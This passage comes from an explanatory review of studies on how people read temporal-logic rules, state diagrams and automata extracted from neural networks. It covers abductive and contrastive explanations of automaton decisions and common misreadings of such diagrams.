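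Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, did test readers, using signal temporal logic, which adds numerical thresholds and time limits to the operators above. Each of the 62 participants saw starting positions in a game of capture the flag and a rule for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could obey the rule.

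The participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rules in the study were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People who knew formal methods tended to do better, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

Each participant saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but accuracy didn't differ significantly among the three formats. The difficulty can't lie only in unfamiliar symbols, since the text had none. Participants did well on valid rules and badly on rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

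Checking a single sequence is easier. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers with some training in LTL whether a particular sequence satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found higher accuracy than in their own study, though again with a bias towards saying yes. The participants' training may explain part of the gap, as may their having two answers to choose from instead of three.

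*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tried to improve people's performance with active learning, in which they work through the material instead of only reading it. Accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between participants who had active learning, active learning with feedback, or neither.

None of these experiments included a state diagram, so they don't show whether people understand diagrams better than formulas. But someone who checks a diagram to make sure no path leads to a forbidden node also has to consider every path, and may stop after finding a few safe ones. It is safer to have a program do this search. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal logic is interpretable, and found that none had tested this on people other than their own authors.

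### Diagrams with many nodes or nested states

Research on graph drawing suggests roughly how large a diagram can be before it becomes hard to read. Mohammad Ghoniem, Jean-Daniel Fekete and Philippe Castagliola (2004) compared drawings, in which nodes are circles joined by lines, with matrices, in which each row and column is a node and a filled cell marks a connection. Readers performed seven tasks, such as finding the node with the most connections. When there were more than 20 nodes, they did better with matrices on most tasks. Drawings remained better only for finding a path between two nodes.

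If this result carries over to state graphs, DeepSeer's 40 nodes are too many for most purposes, while a graph of an agent's eight types of behaviour is still small enough. A drawing may still be better for following a trace, which is a path task, but a matrix would probably be better for a question such as "which states can lead to this one?" However, the experiment used random graphs without meaningful labels, and readers who know what the nodes stand for may be able to handle more of them.

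Another way to simplify a large diagram is to draw a box around several states and let one arrow from the box stand for an arrow from each state inside. In the automaton for "no three 0s in a row", a 1 leads back to the start from each of the three states that haven't broken the rule. With a box around those three, one arrow marked 1 replaces three, but the reader has to remember that it applies to every state in the box.

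Software engineers use such nested states in diagrams called statecharts. José Cruz-Lemus and colleagues (2009) combined the results of five experiments on students and professionals. Nesting seemed to help people acquire knowledge from a diagram, but the results cast doubt on whether it helped them understand or remember it better. The diagrams were small enough to study in a limited time, so nesting might be more useful in larger ones.

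### Why did the machine accept bbbbb?

A reader can follow an exact graph correctly and still infer the wrong reason for an answer from the trace. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) describes a six-state automaton reading the word bbbbb. It passes through states 0, 2, 5, 5, 5 and 5. State 5 accepts, and no letter leads out of it, so a reader would probably conclude that the first two letters determined the answer. But the automaton accepts every five-letter word whose third letter is b, so the third letter is enough by itself.

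An automaton with these transitions behaves in this way:

| State | What it has read | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | a | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | b | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | two letters, not both b | 4 | 5 |
| 4 (rejects) | a word that can no longer succeed | 4 | 4 |
| 5 (accepts) | a word that can no longer fail | 5 | 5 |

The automaton accepts a word if the first two letters are both b or if the third letter is b. The trace shows only the first condition met.

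Cuartas Granada and colleagues define an abductive explanation as a set of letters that guarantees the answer. Every word of the same length with those letters in the same positions gets the same answer, and no letter can be dropped from the set without losing that guarantee. For bbbbb, the first two letters together form one such explanation, and the third letter alone forms another.

A contrastive explanation is a smallest possible set of letters that someone could change to get a different answer. Here it is either letters 1 and 3 or letters 2 and 3. For example, changing letters 1 and 3 gives ababb, which the automaton rejects. Every contrastive explanation shares at least one letter with every abductive one, because otherwise someone could get a different answer without changing any of the letters that guarantee the original one.

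A simple procedure finds one abductive explanation. It goes through the word and allows each letter in turn to become any letter. If the automaton would still accept every possible result, the letter stays free. Otherwise, it is part of the explanation. For bbbbb, going from left to right frees the first two letters and leaves letter 3, while going from right to left frees the last three and leaves letters 1 and 2.

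Because the order affects the result, Cuartas Granada and colleagues list all the explanations and calculate the share that contain each letter. In this automaton, each of the first three letters appears in one of the two explanations and gets a score of 1/2. The last two letters score zero. Finding one explanation is fast, but the number of explanations can grow exponentially.

For some languages, an abductive explanation is far shorter than the graph. A deterministic automaton that accepts words whose tenth letter from the end is b needs 1,024 states because it has to track the last ten letters, but one letter explains each acceptance. For parity, the two-state diagram is more helpful. Changing any symbol of 1011 changes the answer, so the only abductive explanation contains all four symbols.

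The explanations are guaranteed correct for the automaton, but not for any network it was extracted from. Cuartas Granada and colleagues also argue from examples that traces can mislead people. Measuring how often this happens would require an experiment in which people see the diagram and say which letters matter.

### Likely misreadings

Readers may assume that a missing arrow means a move is impossible, but the move may only have been rare or absent from the recorded runs. A second experiment by Boggess and colleagues comes closest to testing this. In it, 21 people read short explanations of when robots do a task and what they do next. One version listed only certain conditions and tasks, derived from each robot's graph separately. The other also mentioned tasks that "may" be involved. Participants made far better predictions with the second version, and this time they also rated it higher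 on all seven measures. This suggests that showing uncertainty helps, but the experiment used sentences rather than diagrams, so it didn't test how people interpret missing arrows.

When a whole situation is missing from a graph, readers have to guess what the agent would do in it. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) found that people who see examples of an agent's behaviour fill such gaps in different ways in different contexts. They may expect the agent to act as it did in similar situations, or infer its goal and work out which actions would achieve it. Someone who inferred that the goal of the Overcooked agent described earlier was to deliver soup wouldn't have expected it to get stuck in front of the onion.

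A reader could mistake a node's label for a concept that the model uses. In DeepSeer's diagram of the toxicity network, the phrases listed for state 39 include "stupid" and "idiot", so a reader might call it the insult state. But the network leaned towards a positive prediction on 11% of the visits to this state. The phrases "hypocrisy", "suck it up" and "ignorant of" share a state sequence but have little in common beyond their tone. The published study doesn't test whether the labels mislead people. An experimenter could test this by asking readers which new phrases would lead to a node and comparing their answers with the network's activations.

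People can easily mistake frequent patterns for causes, as an example in the DeepSeer paper shows. An imaginary developer investigates a toxic comment that the network labelled positive. The prediction changes from negative to positive at the word "quarters", and the developer searches the training data and finds that 27 of the 28 comments containing this word are positive. The developer concludes that the network has learned a false association between the word and positive comments. But 92% of all the training comments are positive, so we would expect about 26 of any 28 to be positive. For a word unrelated to the label, at least 27 of 28 comments would be positive about a third of the time. Replacing "quarters" with other words and running the network again would be a better test. The study of DeepSeer didn't measure how often people make this mistake, and grading their answers against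 a key based on hidden states and training data wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

A tidy diagram may also seem more accurate than it is. The news network's diagram would look as neat as the others, although its states give the wrong label for about one article in seven. The merged Markov chain's graph looked right but gave the wrong lengths for visits to a node. Siu and colleagues' results suggest that such errors can't be detected from readers' confidence, but they didn't vary how tidy the material looked. One DeepSeer user asked for a confidence score for the explanation itself. To test the effect of layout, researchers could draw an accurate graph and a deliberately corrupted one in the same style, then ask people to predict the model's outputs and say how sure they are.
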